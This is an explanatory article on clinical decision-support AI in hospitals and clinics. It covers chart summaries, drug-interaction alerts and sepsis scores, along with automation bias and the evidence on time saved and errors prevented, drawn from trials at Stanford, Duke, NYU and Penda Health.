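# Clinical decision-support AI: using chart summaries and alerts without handing them the decision

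## What decision-support tools do and how advice gains authority

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician patient-specific information or advice for a decision. Examples include a warning that two medicines clash, a score that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, and a one-page summary of a long medical history. *Artificial intelligence‐based clinical decision support in modern medical physics* uses Wyatt and Spiegelhalter's definition, which requires at least two items of patient data and advice specific to the case, and so excludes textbooks and search engines. Much of this software now runs inside the electronic health record (EHR), where a hospital or clinic keeps and uses a patient's notes, results, orders and medication list. Officially, the software's output is advice and the clinician makes the decision.

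The first systems appeared in the early 1970s. *The iOSC3 System* lists three of the best known: AAPHelp for acute abdominal pain, INTERNIST-I for internal medicine, and MYCIN for blood infections and the antibiotics to treat them. MYCIN, a Stanford program, applied if-then rules that captured the knowledge of medical experts. As *A Multimedia Interactive Education System for Prostate Cancer Patients* describes, a physician had to ask MYCIN for advice, then answer its questions and supply laboratory results. Designers at first expected such programs to take over the clinician's decision one day, and later adopted the more modest aim of helping the clinician decide.

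Decision support moved into the EHR during the 1990s and 2000s, according to *Harnessing the power of clinical decision support systems*. There, software with access to the medicine list could warn doctors as they prescribed, without waiting for a question. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, list such alerts among the forms of decision support that clinicians encounter most often. The newest tools use large language models (LLMs), AI models that generate text and can summarise records or answer clinical questions. In 2025, Stanford Medicine introduced one such tool, ChatEHR, which clinicians use to ask questions about a patient's record, according to Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* (2026).

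### One patient, several tools

A hypothetical patient helps show where each tool acts. She is 74, takes warfarin (a medicine that slows clotting) for an irregular heartbeat, and comes to a clinic with a cough and a fever. Her record is several hundred pages long. One page is a scanned letter about a severe allergic reaction to penicillin, but nobody added the allergy to her allergy list.

Before seeing the patient, the clinician reads a chart summary, a short account of the record that software generates from its notes and data. It lists her heart condition, her warfarin and her last admission, but omits the letter. A missing fact is relevant information that a summary leaves out, and a fabrication is a statement that nothing in the record supports. A good summary can also bring up information that a hurried reader would miss. In a testimonial, which is no substitute for a trial, one Stanford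 physician credited ChatEHR with finding critical information deep in a cancer patient's record, which helped a team that included six pathologists settle the diagnosis.

After the examination, the clinician types the findings into an LLM and asks what might explain them. The LLM lists pneumonia first, then heart failure, then a clot in the lung, with a sentence or two on each. *A roadmap for medical large language models* (2026) describes this use and adds that a merely plausible suggestion without context can sway judgement. Here pneumonia is a good suggestion, and a chest X-ray supports it.

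The clinician prescribes clarithromycin, an antibiotic that can strengthen the effect of warfarin and so cause bleeding. An interaction alert appears, warning that two medicines, or a medicine and a patient's condition, may cause harm together. In the simulated system that Lyell and colleagues used, an alert gave a general warning, then the details and a link to a drug reference. The prescriber then had to either remove the medicine, or override (dismiss) the alert and enter a reason. The clinician in the example replaces clarithromycin with amoxicillin, a penicillin. No allergy warning appears, because the allergy list is empty.

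Suppose she survives the reaction, but the infection worsens and an ambulance takes her to hospital. In the emergency department, a statistical model recalculates her risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The model described in Fortune's *1 in 3 Americans who die in hospital had sepsis* (2024) uses more than 150 variables, including vital signs, laboratory results, medicines and medical history, and notifies the nurses when the risk is high. It sends no alert if another condition explains the pattern better, and it can leave a case unclassified if the case is unlike any in its data.

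Once she is on the ward, another score estimates whether she is deteriorating. CU Anschutz's *Nurses power AI model to improve care of hospitalized patients* describes one such score, CONCERN. Nurses who worry about a patient change how they monitor that patient, and CONCERN uses the resulting patterns in their documentation.

### What a clinician can check

Behind these tools lie fixed rules, statistical predictions and generated text. They differ most in what a clinician can do to verify them.

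| | Takes in | Returns | How a clinician can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule (interaction alert) | Coded entries such as medicines, diagnoses and allergies | The same warning whenever the same entries occur, usually with the reason | Look up the rule in a drug reference and ask whether it fits this patient |
| Statistical prediction (sepsis or deterioration score) | Many measurements, updated through the stay | A score, or a notice when the score passes a threshold | Examine the patient, and find out how often past alerts in this hospital were right |
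| Generated text (chart summary, diagnostic suggestion) | Free-text notes, coded data and the clinician's question | Fluent prose, which may vary from one run to the next | Trace statements back to the record, and test each diagnosis against the findings |

In sepsis detection, replacing a rule with a predictive model can reduce false alarms, but it makes alerts harder to check. Under the usual rule, clinicians should take notice when a patient has any two of four warning signs, which anyone can verify by counting. But many patients have two of the four at some point in an ordinary hospital stay, as the computer scientist Suchi Saria told Scientific American in a separate article on sepsis software, so a program that applies the rule produces many false alarms. A learned model can be more selective, but nobody at the bedside can redo a calculation with 150 variables. A nurse can still examine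 the patient, which may settle whether the patient has sepsis but won't reveal which variables produced the score.

The CONCERN score is based partly on nurses' worry, so a high score partly reflects that worry. This may be useful, because a doctor who is seldom on the ward can learn of a nurse's concern from the score. But a doctor who treats the nurse's concern and the score as independent opinions is counting some of the same evidence twice.

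Fabrications in generated text are easy to check because the text is in plain language and the clinician can quickly open the record and see that a statement has no source. Omissions are harder to catch because the summary gives the clinician nothing to look up. The only sure way to find the penicillin letter was to read the record, which is the work the summary was meant to save. Fluent, assured prose may also make a summary seem more reliable than it is. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, calls this plausible but notes that the studies it identified had not tested it directly.

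### Automation bias and its two errors

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated output instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. Goddard (2012), in *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support*, traces the term to a 1999 experiment by Skitka and colleagues, in which students did a flight simulation. Students who had unreliable automated advice made more errors on some tasks than students who had none, and they often followed the advice even after a warning that it was not fully reliable.

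Two reviews brought the idea of automation bias into general use. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluded that both experts and novices show the bias, and that neither training nor instructions prevent it. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011), in *Automation bias*, reviewed 74 studies with a focus on health care, but listed training among the things that may reduce the bias. Both findings can be right if training reduces the bias without eliminating it.

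One of the two kinds of error this bias produces is the commission error, in which a clinician follows wrong advice. *Black Box Warning*, an article on LLMs in infectious disease, describes a study in which clinicians accepted computer readings of heart tracings that mistakenly reported atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, and some patients then received heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners they did not need.

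An omission error is a clinician's failure to notice or act because the tool gave no prompt. In the amoxicillin case, the summary was defective because it left out the allergy, but the omission error was the clinician's failure to ask the patient about allergies. The clinician would very probably have asked in a clinic with no software, but instead relied on the empty allergy list and the absence of an alert. Lyell and colleagues produced the same effect in an experiment with 120 medical students, who missed more dangerous prescriptions when the software failed to flag them than when they had no software.

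Omission errors are probably harder to guard against than commission errors. A clinician can see wrong advice on the screen and may doubt it, but has no prompt to look for a problem when the tool gives no alert. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (Challen et al., 2019) reports that people are said to be most inclined to defer to automation when the machine classifies a case as normal.

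### When deference is reasonable

Deferring to software can still be reasonable. Clinicians act every day on laboratory results they have not verified, and they are right to, because the laboratory is usually correct and checking would take time away from other patients. The same reasoning applies to software if it is right often enough.

The prescribing experiment allows a rough estimate of how often the software must work to reduce errors overall. Each case that the students worked through contained one dangerous prescription. Counting both the dangerous prescriptions they let through and the safe medicines they withheld, the students made about 57 errors per 100 cases with no software and about 14 with software that worked. With software that both missed the danger and raised a false alarm, they made about 142, because a student could make both errors in one case. On these figures, students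 who behaved as these did would make fewer errors with the software than without it if it worked in more than two cases out of three.

This calculation is crude because it counts a withheld medicine as heavily as a dangerous one and uses cases with exactly one planted error each, unlike those of real patients. Still, the result is consistent with a study of practising doctors. Goddard gave 26 general practitioners advice that was right 70% of the time. Their accuracy rose from 50.4% to 58.3%, even though they switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in 5.2% of cases.

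An average of this kind can justify relying on the tool in general, but not for a patient about whom the clinician has information that the tool lacks. Clinicians often have such information, and deferring to the tool does harm when it stops them from using it. Ziad Obermeyer of the University of California, Berkeley, gave Scientific American two examples that seldom reach the record: how patients answer questions and how they walk.

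The conditions that make people want to defer to a tool also make its errors hard to catch. Challen and colleagues write that people are least likely to notice a mistake when the system has generally been reliable, when they have several tasks at once and when their shift is nearly over. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) found that pathology experts relied more on AI estimates when time was short. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment outside medicine in which 2,784 people checked AI-assisted annotations and were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra work.

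Clinicians also err by ignoring advice that would have helped. Goddard notes that more has been written about this error than about overreliance. One cause is alert fatigue, in which clinicians pay less attention to warnings after seeing many irrelevant ones. A hospital that simply urged its staff to distrust the software would therefore risk making them ignore more useful advice.

### From advice to authority

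Colleagues can press a clinician to follow an alert. Adam Hart, a nurse in Henderson, Nevada, described one such case to Scientific American. An elderly woman arrived in his emergency department with dangerously low blood pressure, and the hospital's AI system raised a sepsis flag. Protocol called for intravenous fluids, and the charge nurse told Hart to start them. Hart had seen a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone and warned that, because her kidneys were failing, the fluid could collect in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to go ahead anyway because of the alert. Hart refused. A physician who overheard the argument ordered dopamine instead, to raise her blood pressure without adding fluid. The hospital would not comment on the case, but said that AI supports its teams' judgement and does not supersede it.

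No rule gave the alert authority over the decision, but Hart had to justify departing from it, while the charge nurse could cite it as reason enough. Such advice has de facto authority because people either follow it or must justify not following it.

In one account, advice gains authority in four steps, which chart summaries can illustrate. First, a clinician finds the summaries right for weeks and stops opening the old notes. Second, colleagues do the same, visits get quicker, and the clinic cuts appointments from twenty minutes to fifteen, so anyone who still wants to read the record must run late. Third, a manager or a protocol requires clinicians to explain why they departed from the software's output, but not why they followed it. Finally, new staff learn the job with the tool, and courts may make it part of the standard of care, the conduct the law expects of a reasonably competent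 clinician in the circumstances. By then, clinicians protect themselves by following the advice, even if it is wrong for the patient.

This is a hypothesis, and Hart's case bears on only part of it. It fits the third step well, but it is one nurse's recollection and does not explain how the alert became part of the protocol. Other evidence fits more loosely. The simulated prescribing system described above required a reason for an override but none for compliance, which matches the third step on a small scale. At a Kaiser Permanente hospital in Modesto, California, policy requires bedside staff to evaluate every alert from a central monitoring team, although a nurse there, Elven Mitchell, estimates that roughly half are false positives. A duty to evaluate alerts is much weaker than a duty to follow them, and Kaiser maintains that decisions remain with its care teams. *A New Argument for No-Fault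 Compensation in Health Care* imagines a junior doctor whose departmental guideline directs her to an AI system for chest pain, and questions whether such a system would merely advise her. This thought experiment can make the worry precise, but it does not show how common the situation is.

At least two other explanations fit the evidence. The authority may have come from the sepsis protocol. Suspected sepsis calls for speed however the suspicion arises, so a charge nurse who had counted two warning signs by hand might have given Hart the same order. Or the authority may come from hospital policy. A hospital can write a new score into policy on the day it is installed, before any clinician has had time to depend on it. In that case, a remedy aimed at individual habits would not address the cause.

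The process by which advice gains authority can stop partway. UC Davis Health piloted a wearable monitor, the BioButton, on a bone marrow transplant unit for about a year. Nurses there found its alerts vague, and UC Davis Health then dropped the device because the alerts offered no clear advantage over existing monitoring.

Dated records could help distinguish these accounts. If habit comes first, overrides should become rarer and appointments shorter before any policy requires staff to explain overrides, and overrides should fall by more than improvements in the tool's accuracy can explain. If policy comes first, these changes should follow it. If the protocol gives the advice its authority, staff should meet the same resistance when they object to an order that began with a paper checklist.

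Asking clinicians to explain why they depart from a tool's advice may also be sensible. Where the tool has proved more accurate than unaided judgement in a particular hospital, this could protect patients from careless overrides. Much then depends on how the hospital responds when a clinician gives a good reason. Hart had a good reason, but by his account the woman avoided the fluids because he refused an instruction and a doctor happened to be within earshot.

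## Establishing whether the tool saves time or prevents errors

A hospital should have evidence that a tool does some good before it expects staff to explain why they depart from the tool's advice. The tool might save clinicians time, reduce errors, or improve patients' health, but evidence of one benefit does not establish the others. A clinician who finishes with a chart five minutes sooner may have skipped something important. Withholding a needless antibiotic from a patient with a cold avoids an error, but the patient would have recovered either way. A tool's warnings may also reduce errors but slow clinicians down, because they take time to read and act on.

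The right measure depends on why a clinic wants the tool. If it buys chart summaries to shorten preparation, it can measure preparation time from its EHR logs, as long as it also checks that the work is no worse. If it wants warnings about misdiagnosis, someone needs to review the diagnoses. Both uses need a comparison, preferably with similar clinicians working without the tool during the same weeks, because workloads and habits also change for other reasons.

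### Time saved, as clinicians feel it and as logs record it

Clinicians can badly misjudge how much time a tool saves, though their impressions are the easiest evidence to collect. Researchers at Stanford built MedAgentBrief, an LLM tool that drafts discharge summaries. For ten weeks from August 2025, 11 physicians on a 24-bed unit received a draft for each patient every morning and could use or ignore it. They believed the tool saved them more than 10 minutes per summary, but EHR logs showed a saving of three minutes at best, according to Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026). TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* reports that nearly a third of the clinicians put the saving above 15 minutes. Only seven physicians had earlier logs for comparison, and two of those became slower.

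The researchers think checking a draft felt like less effort than writing one. The logs may also have missed some of the time saved, because they counted time spent in the discharge summary but not time spent reading notes elsewhere in the record. April Liang, a physician and co-author of the study, said she had not saved much time. She valued the drafts most for complex patients she met shortly before discharge, and one draft drew her attention to a patient's anaemia.

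The physicians' average burnout score fell from 1.75 to 1.20 on a scale of 0 to 4. The researchers attribute this to "cognitive offloading", meaning the tool took over some of the mental work. But three of the ten physicians who answered the survey reported a higher mental load than before, and the average workload score did not change significantly. The study had no comparison group, so something else during those ten weeks may have lowered the burnout scores. Stanford switched MedAgentBrief off in April 2026 to make way for a similar tool from its EHR supplier, which will need its own evaluation.

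In outpatient clinics, users' impressions of time saved also differed from the logs. Silberlust, Solanki and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-generated encounter summaries*, studied 22 volunteers at NYU Langone Health who used chart summaries from Epic, an EHR supplier. After a month, 55% said the summaries saved time. Among the 17 with complete logs, average chart review time fell from 3 minutes 22 seconds to 3 minutes 4 seconds per visit, a difference that could be due to chance, and six took longer than before.

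The six slowest reviewers at NYU saved more, about 49 seconds per visit. Some of that gain may not have come from the tool, because people who are unusually slow in one period tend to be closer to average in the next anyway. Without a control group, nobody can separate the two effects, so it isn't clear that a clinic should offer summaries to slow readers first. Nearly a quarter of the clinicians also said they sometimes skipped full notes because of the summary. Some of the time saved may therefore have come from reading less, which is safe only if the summary contains everything important.

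A controlled trial at Duke found a larger saving. Gao, Balu and colleagues, in *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, tested an LLM tool that searches a patient's record and links each statement in its answer to a source. Twenty clinicians and other staff each completed ten realistic tasks, five with Scout and five with the EHR alone, in random order. The average time fell from 9.67 minutes to 6.03, including the wait for Scout's answers. Senior physicians then graded the work without knowing which tasks had been done with Scout. The work done with Scout was no worse by the trial's criteria, and it scored 0.84 points higher for completeness on a scale of 0 to 10. Yet participants rated their own performance slightly lower when they used Scout, so they seem to have underestimated the quality of that work. The Stanford physicians had erred in the other direction by overestimating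 the time they saved.

The Duke trial probably shows how much time such a tool can save on a suitable task. The investigators excluded anyone who already knew the patients, so participants had to find everything in the record, while a clinician who has treated someone for years has less to look up. Duke also built the tool it tested, and the physicians who graded the work had written the tasks. In a separate three-month pilot, more than 200 staff sent Scout 6,641 queries, which shows demand for the tool, but the pilot did not measure whether they finished their work sooner.

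A larger trial may help settle the matter for outpatient chart summaries. Syfrah (2026), a website that republishes trial registrations, lists it as NCT07438743. UCLA Health planned to randomly assign 284 outpatient clinicians to Epic's chart summaries or to usual practice. The main outcome is how demanding clinicians rate preparing for a visit, and time in the chart is a secondary outcome. The registration gives 1 May 2026 as the completion date, although a 90-day follow-up that began on 23 February would have run until late May. The registration contains no results, and none appear to have been published by early October 2026. UCLA's *Epic Generative Artificial Intelligence Chart Summarization Tool* describes the trial as preceding a system-wide roll-out, so the results may affect how UCLA uses the summaries more than whether it adopts them.

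Ambient scribes, which record a consultation and draft the note, raise the same question. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) describes a randomised trial of two such products among 238 physicians in 14 specialties. UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* reports that the investigators want longer studies at several institutions to measure the quality and cost of care. *Ambient Documentation Technology in Clinician Experience of Documentation Burden and Burnout* reports that the share of surveyed clinicians with burnout at Mass General Brigham fell from 50.6% to 29.4% in 42 days. But more than a third of those clinicians used the drafts in fewer than a quarter of their visits, if at all, so time savings are unlikely to explain the whole improvement.

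### Fewer errors at Penda Health

Some of the most detailed evidence on errors comes from Penda Health, a network of 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma in clinical medicine. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda developed its tool, AI Consult. In the first version, introduced in February 2024, clinicians clicked a button to get an LLM's comments on the visit. They used it in only about 60% of visits, and often did not act on correct comments.

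The second version, from January 2025, runs without a request. When a clinician finishes typing in a field such as the history, diagnosis or medicines and moves to another, the EHR sends the record so far to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. The model also receives a summary of the relevant guidelines and examples of how to grade problems. Within about three seconds it returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action:

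- Green appears as a tick and means that the model found no concern.
- Yellow appears as a bell, which the clinician may open or ignore.
- Red opens a window about a possible danger to the patient. The clinician must acknowledge it before continuing, but need not change anything.

Penda first planned to run the check only when a patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change. Penda also had to relax the rules for red alerts about incomplete histories, because early versions raised too many.

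From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. For the other half, the software ran without showing its warnings, so researchers could see which ones it would have raised. A panel of 108 physicians then rated the records of 5,666 visits, randomly sampled from nearly 40,000, without knowing which clinicians had the tool. In the main study period, which began in March, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%). These results imply about 29 diagnostic errors per 100 visits with the tool, compared with about 35 without it, and about 49 treatment errors, compared with about 57.

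The ratings were a rough measure, however. When two physicians rated the same visit, they agreed on whether it contained an error only modestly more often than they would have by chance. The raters also saw only what the clinician had written, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, so some may have recorded their care more fully without giving better care. This could help explain why history-taking errors fell the most, by 32%. OpenAI, whose model Penda was using, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

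The benefit also depended on how Penda managed its staff. In February, when clinicians had received only initial training, the reductions were 6% for diagnosis and 4% for treatment, small enough to be due to chance. At the start, clinicians who could see the red alerts left about as many problems unresolved as those who could not. Penda then coached them, appointed champions in each clinic, and told each one how often they left an alert red and how they ranked among colleagues. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to 20%, compared with 40% in the group without the tool. The share of visits where the first check came back red also fell, from 45% to 35%, which suggests clinicians were learning to avoid some mistakes before the software flagged them.

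So the 16% and 13% reductions reflect both the software and a campaign to make people act on it. Such a campaign can give the software's advice authority in practice, because a clinician who rejects a red alert for a good reason gets the same mark as one who ignores it. One clinician complained that the software marked injections red even when the notes explained that the patient was vomiting and could not keep medicine down.

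The reduction in errors came with longer visits. Clinicians spent a median of 16.4 minutes per visit with the tool and 13.0 without it. The study also did not establish that patients felt better. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the group with the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. That difference could be due to chance, and only about 39% of patients answered.

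Korom and colleagues also found that patients' behaviour can be a misleading measure of care. Patients given medicines that reviewers judged inappropriate were less likely to seek care elsewhere than patients given only appropriate ones (7.9% against 12.3%). The first group may have got the medicine they came for. A clinic that counted visits to other providers as failures could penalise good prescribing.

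### Whether patients did better

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, published by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues in June 2026, reports a second study at Penda, with patients' health as the main outcome. The investigators randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to work with AI Consult and 51 to work without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics between April and July 2025. They assigned officers rather than individual patients because an officer may apply what they learn from an alert to later patients.

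Under the trial's definition, treatment failed if the patient returned within 14 days with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned higher-level care, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis or death in that time. Callers who did not know each patient's group telephoned on days 3 and 14, and a panel of physicians judged the reported events. Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI Consult group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the other group.

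These crude rates slightly favour working without the tool. But after adjustment for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77). Because failures were so rare, the risk of failure was also roughly 23% lower.

The two results can be opposite if the groups' patients came from different clinics. In the invented example below, the tool reduces failures by a fifth in both clinics, but most patients in the tool group attend the clinic where failure is more common.

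| | Failures without the tool | Failures with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) | 96 of 3,000 (3.2%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) |
| Both clinics together | 70 of 4,000 (1.75%) | 104 of 4,000 (2.6%) |

The real trial had such imbalances. The Zimmerman clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI Consult group and 401 in the other, while the Pipeline clinic had 90 and 585. If failures were more common at clinics like Zimmerman for reasons unrelated to the tool, the crude rates would make the tool look worse than it was. The estimate favoured the tool in 14 of the 16 clinics. This fits the explanation but supports it only weakly, because the statistical method pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average.

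The adjusted result is the better guide, but it does not establish a benefit, because its 95% confidence interval (0.55 to 1.08) includes both no effect and a substantial one. The investigators estimate that the effect lies between 13 fewer failures and 1 more per 1,000 patients. They found no sign that the tool caused serious harm, though the trial was too small to rule out rare harms.

The results were better for the quality of the officers' records. Physicians who reviewed 2,000 visits, again without knowing who had the tool, were more likely to rate the diagnosis, notes and treatment plan as good when the officer had used it, with odds ratios of about 1.7 for each. But officers could copy the tool's suggestions into their notes, so better notes did not always mean better care. The investigators detected no difference on narrower measures, such as correct use of antibiotics and treatment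 of high blood pressure. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 US cents per patient, while running the LLM cost about 4 cents. The median consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups, so the extra three minutes seen in the earlier study did not recur.

Better decisions may have had only a limited effect on patients' outcomes. Alastair Denniston, one of the investigators, points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many primary care patients have conditions that clear up without treatment. Penda's existing audits and staff feedback may also have left fewer mistakes to prevent. The trial began four days after the earlier study ended, so some officers in the group without the tool may have used it for weeks beforehand. If they still applied what they had learned, the difference between the groups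 would have been smaller.

### Good advice that clinicians did not follow

In the trial, Penda offered no extra incentive to act on the alerts. Agweyu and colleagues had physicians review 1,000 pieces of advice that accompanied red alerts, and the reviewers rated 91.8% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3%, and not at all in 23.2%. So officers did not fully follow sound advice in at least 723 of the 1,000 cases. This is strong evidence that clinicians can underuse good advice even when they must acknowledge it on screen.

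The reviewers also judged 716 of the officers' decisions about whether to follow the advice (71.6%) to be unjustified. Officers rejected the advice outright in only 232 cases, so in at least 484 of the unjustified decisions they had followed it at least in part. Many had probably done some of what the alert recommended but left out a step that the reviewers thought necessary. The 71.6% figure therefore overstates how often officers ignored good advice.

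The review cannot show why officers left out what the tool advised. An officer may have known that the patient could not afford a test, or may have acted on the advice without recording it. The reviewers could also see the tool's advice, which may have shaped their view of what the officer should have done. The review cannot show that patients would have been healthier if officers had followed the advice. Every case began with a red alert, so the review gives no information about dangers that the tool missed. Only 42 pieces of advice were unsafe to any degree, so it is also a poor test of whether officers would resist bad advice. Experiments with planted errors can measure that better.

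In the 2025 study, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after the software produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. Red alerts were not yet appearing reliably on clinicians' screens, and Penda could not establish whether the clinician had seen them. The reason the clinician did not act matters because training might help if the clinician saw and dismissed the alerts, but if they never appeared, Penda needed to repair the software.

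### How many patients an outcome trial needs

The Penda trial was too small to detect a modest benefit. Its designers planned it to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%. That was an ambitious target for a tool that had reduced treatment errors by 13% in the earlier study.

A fall from 2.0% to 1.5% would be a more realistic target. It would mean five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, which is also the trial's own central estimate. For an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size (80% power) at the usual 5% significance level, the number of patients in each group is approximately

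7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the failure rates without and with the tool, and 7.85 follows from the chosen power and significance level. With rates of 0.020 and 0.015, the part in square brackets comes to about 0.0344. Multiplying by 7.85 gives 0.270, and dividing by 0.005 squared gives about 10,800 patients per group. To detect a halving from 2% to 1%, the same formula gives only about 2,300.

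This calculation treats every patient as independent. But the same officer's habits affect all the patients that officer sees, so each additional one provides less new information. The Penda trial's sample size calculation multiplied the sample by 1.5 to allow for this clustering. The same allowance here gives about 16,200 patients per group, or 32,400 in all, whereas the trial analysed 9,347. If treatment failures fell only in proportion to treatment errors, by 13%, a trial would need roughly 43,000 patients per group even before allowing for clustering. The investigators estimate that they would have needed more than 100,000 patients to detect modest effects on hospital admission or death.

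Trials of this kind are much easier where bad outcomes are common. Detecting a fall from 20% to 15%, the same relative reduction as from 2.0% to 1.5%, takes only about 900 patients per group before adjusting for clustering. A hospital may therefore be able to test whether a sepsis alert reduces deaths, especially if it joins with other hospitals. A primary care clinic will usually have to measure errors instead. It would do best to count errors that other research has already linked to serious harm, such as prescribing penicillin to a patient with a severe allergy, and give less weight to whether the notes look more thorough.

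## Checking a chart summary against the record

A chart summary that omits a patient's severe penicillin allergy can lead a clinician to prescribe the drug. A clinic can find such errors only by comparing summaries with the records. Knowing how the software makes a summary helps the clinic correct them, because errors that arise at different steps need different fixes.

### From the record to the summary

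The software first selects which notes to summarize. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026) examines a version of Epic's tool at UC San Diego Health that read discharge summaries, emergency physicians' notes and outpatient physicians' notes. A tool with this selection would miss a nurse's note or a scanned letter, like the one about penicillin in the earlier example. Clinicians could also choose the notes themselves, but that helps only if they already know which ones matter. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) describes another Epic tool, tested at NYU Langone, that drafts the "hospital course", the part of a discharge summary that recounts the stay. The tool skipped notes of about 500 characters or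 fewer, and a warning about a dangerous drug reaction can easily be that short.

The selected notes must then fit within the model's input limit. Developers measure this limit in tokens, pieces of text that average roughly three-quarters of an English word. The San Diego tool allowed 8,192 tokens, or about 6,000 words, for the notes and the summary together, and one physician complained that only two notes fit. The Epic tool in the UCLA trial takes at most 24,000 characters or 30 notes, according to Syfrah, and picks recent notes unless the clinician chooses others. Old facts that still matter, such as an allergy, are therefore at particular risk of being left out.

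At NYU, the developers worked around the limit by summarising in stages. One model summarised each note, and another combined these into daily summaries and then described what had changed from each day to the next. The final draft drew on those descriptions, and Small and colleagues report that it often got the order of events wrong. This could happen if, for example, a note from Tuesday says that the patient started antibiotics "yesterday" and the first model shortens this to "antibiotics started". The final draft may then give Tuesday as the start date.

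Newer models accept far more text, which makes this workaround unnecessary for most records, but their summaries can still leave out important facts. Physicians in San Diego found facts missing even when the tool had included the right note. One summary omitted that a patient was being assessed for a kidney transplant.

The model receives the notes and a prompt with instructions on what to write. The San Diego tool used the same prompt everywhere, although an emergency physician and a family doctor need different facts about a patient. NYU's team first agreed that a good hospital course should be complete, concise, cohesive and free of fabrications, then spent six weeks testing prompts. These aims can conflict, since a model instructed to be brief will usually leave more out.

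The model then generates the summary piece by piece from likely continuations, so plausible wording can replace what is in the record. In San Diego, a cardiology note described a patient's aortic stenosis, a narrowed heart valve, as severe, but the summary called it moderate. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams et al., 2025) lists similar faults. One summary gave the plan from a shift handover as final, although the doctors had since decided that the patient could go home. Another described a former drinker who had never smoked as a former smoker. Reviewers also counted 11 invented follow-up arrangements. The model made a further 15 fabrications where researchers had blacked out parts of the notes, which would not happen with a live record.

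Sometimes a summary includes a false reason for something that did happen. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, one AI summary attributed an increase in a patient's diabetes medicine to worsening control. According to the record, the doctor had raised the dose because the patient tolerated the lower one, and the repeat blood test had not yet been done. Someone who checked only the medicine and the dose would have found no mistake.

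Some tools link each statement in a summary to a source. NYU added such links after its study, according to *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* in Becker's Hospital Review. A link makes a false statement quicker to catch, but only if someone opens it and checks whether the note supports the statement. Links don't help with missing facts, because there is no statement to link.

### Missing facts and misleading emphasis

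When a summary leaves out a fact, such as the penicillin allergy, the reader has nothing to look up. In an article on The Hospitalist's website, Maxim Topaz, a nursing and data science researcher at Columbia University, told Federal Practitioner that omissions in AI-drafted notes are harder to spot than fabrications because the rest of the note still reads coherently. Omissions in chart summaries are harder to spot for the same reason.

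A one-page summary of several hundred pages has to leave out nearly everything, so not every omission is an error. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in dentistry and wider health care, observes that transcription requires fidelity to what people said, while deciding what a record can safely omit requires judgement. A childhood ear infection doesn't belong in a summary for a patient with a cough, but it may belong in one for a hearing clinic. Reviewers can therefore disagree more easily about a missing fact than about a wrong dose.

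A summary can also mislead through what it includes and leaves out, even when every sentence is true. Suppose the 74-year-old woman from the earlier example returns short of breath. One summary mentions her admission for heart failure, her swollen ankles and a recent increase in her water tablets. Another mentions that she missed several doses of warfarin, that her last blood test showed too little effect from it, and that one calf has been painful. All six facts are in her record. A clinician will probably think of heart failure after reading the first summary and a clot in the lung after reading the second.

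Physicians also noticed that the Stanford discharge summary drafts sometimes conveyed diagnostic uncertainty or competing diagnoses incompletely, or gave some details too little emphasis, according to TechTarget. The researchers thought physicians could identify these gaps on review and that the gaps did not alter immediate treatment. But the next doctor, who has not met the patient, may find it harder to tell that a diagnosis was still in doubt. A reviewer should therefore check whether the summary and the record leave the same diagnoses open.

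### How often reviewers find errors

Ten physicians tried the San Diego tool on recent patients' records in August and September 2024 and wrote comments on 147 summaries. Kahl and colleagues counted 71 favourable comments, 46 about missing information, 27 about technical constraints such as the input limit, 20 about confusing content, and 5 about fabricated or otherwise wrong information.

These numbers are not error rates, because nobody searched each record for what its summary lacked, and physicians could report only the gaps they happened to notice. Missing facts may therefore have outnumbered false statements by even more than the comments suggest. Physicians also criticised some summaries that they had rated as positive on the supplier's own form, so the form did not capture every fault they found.

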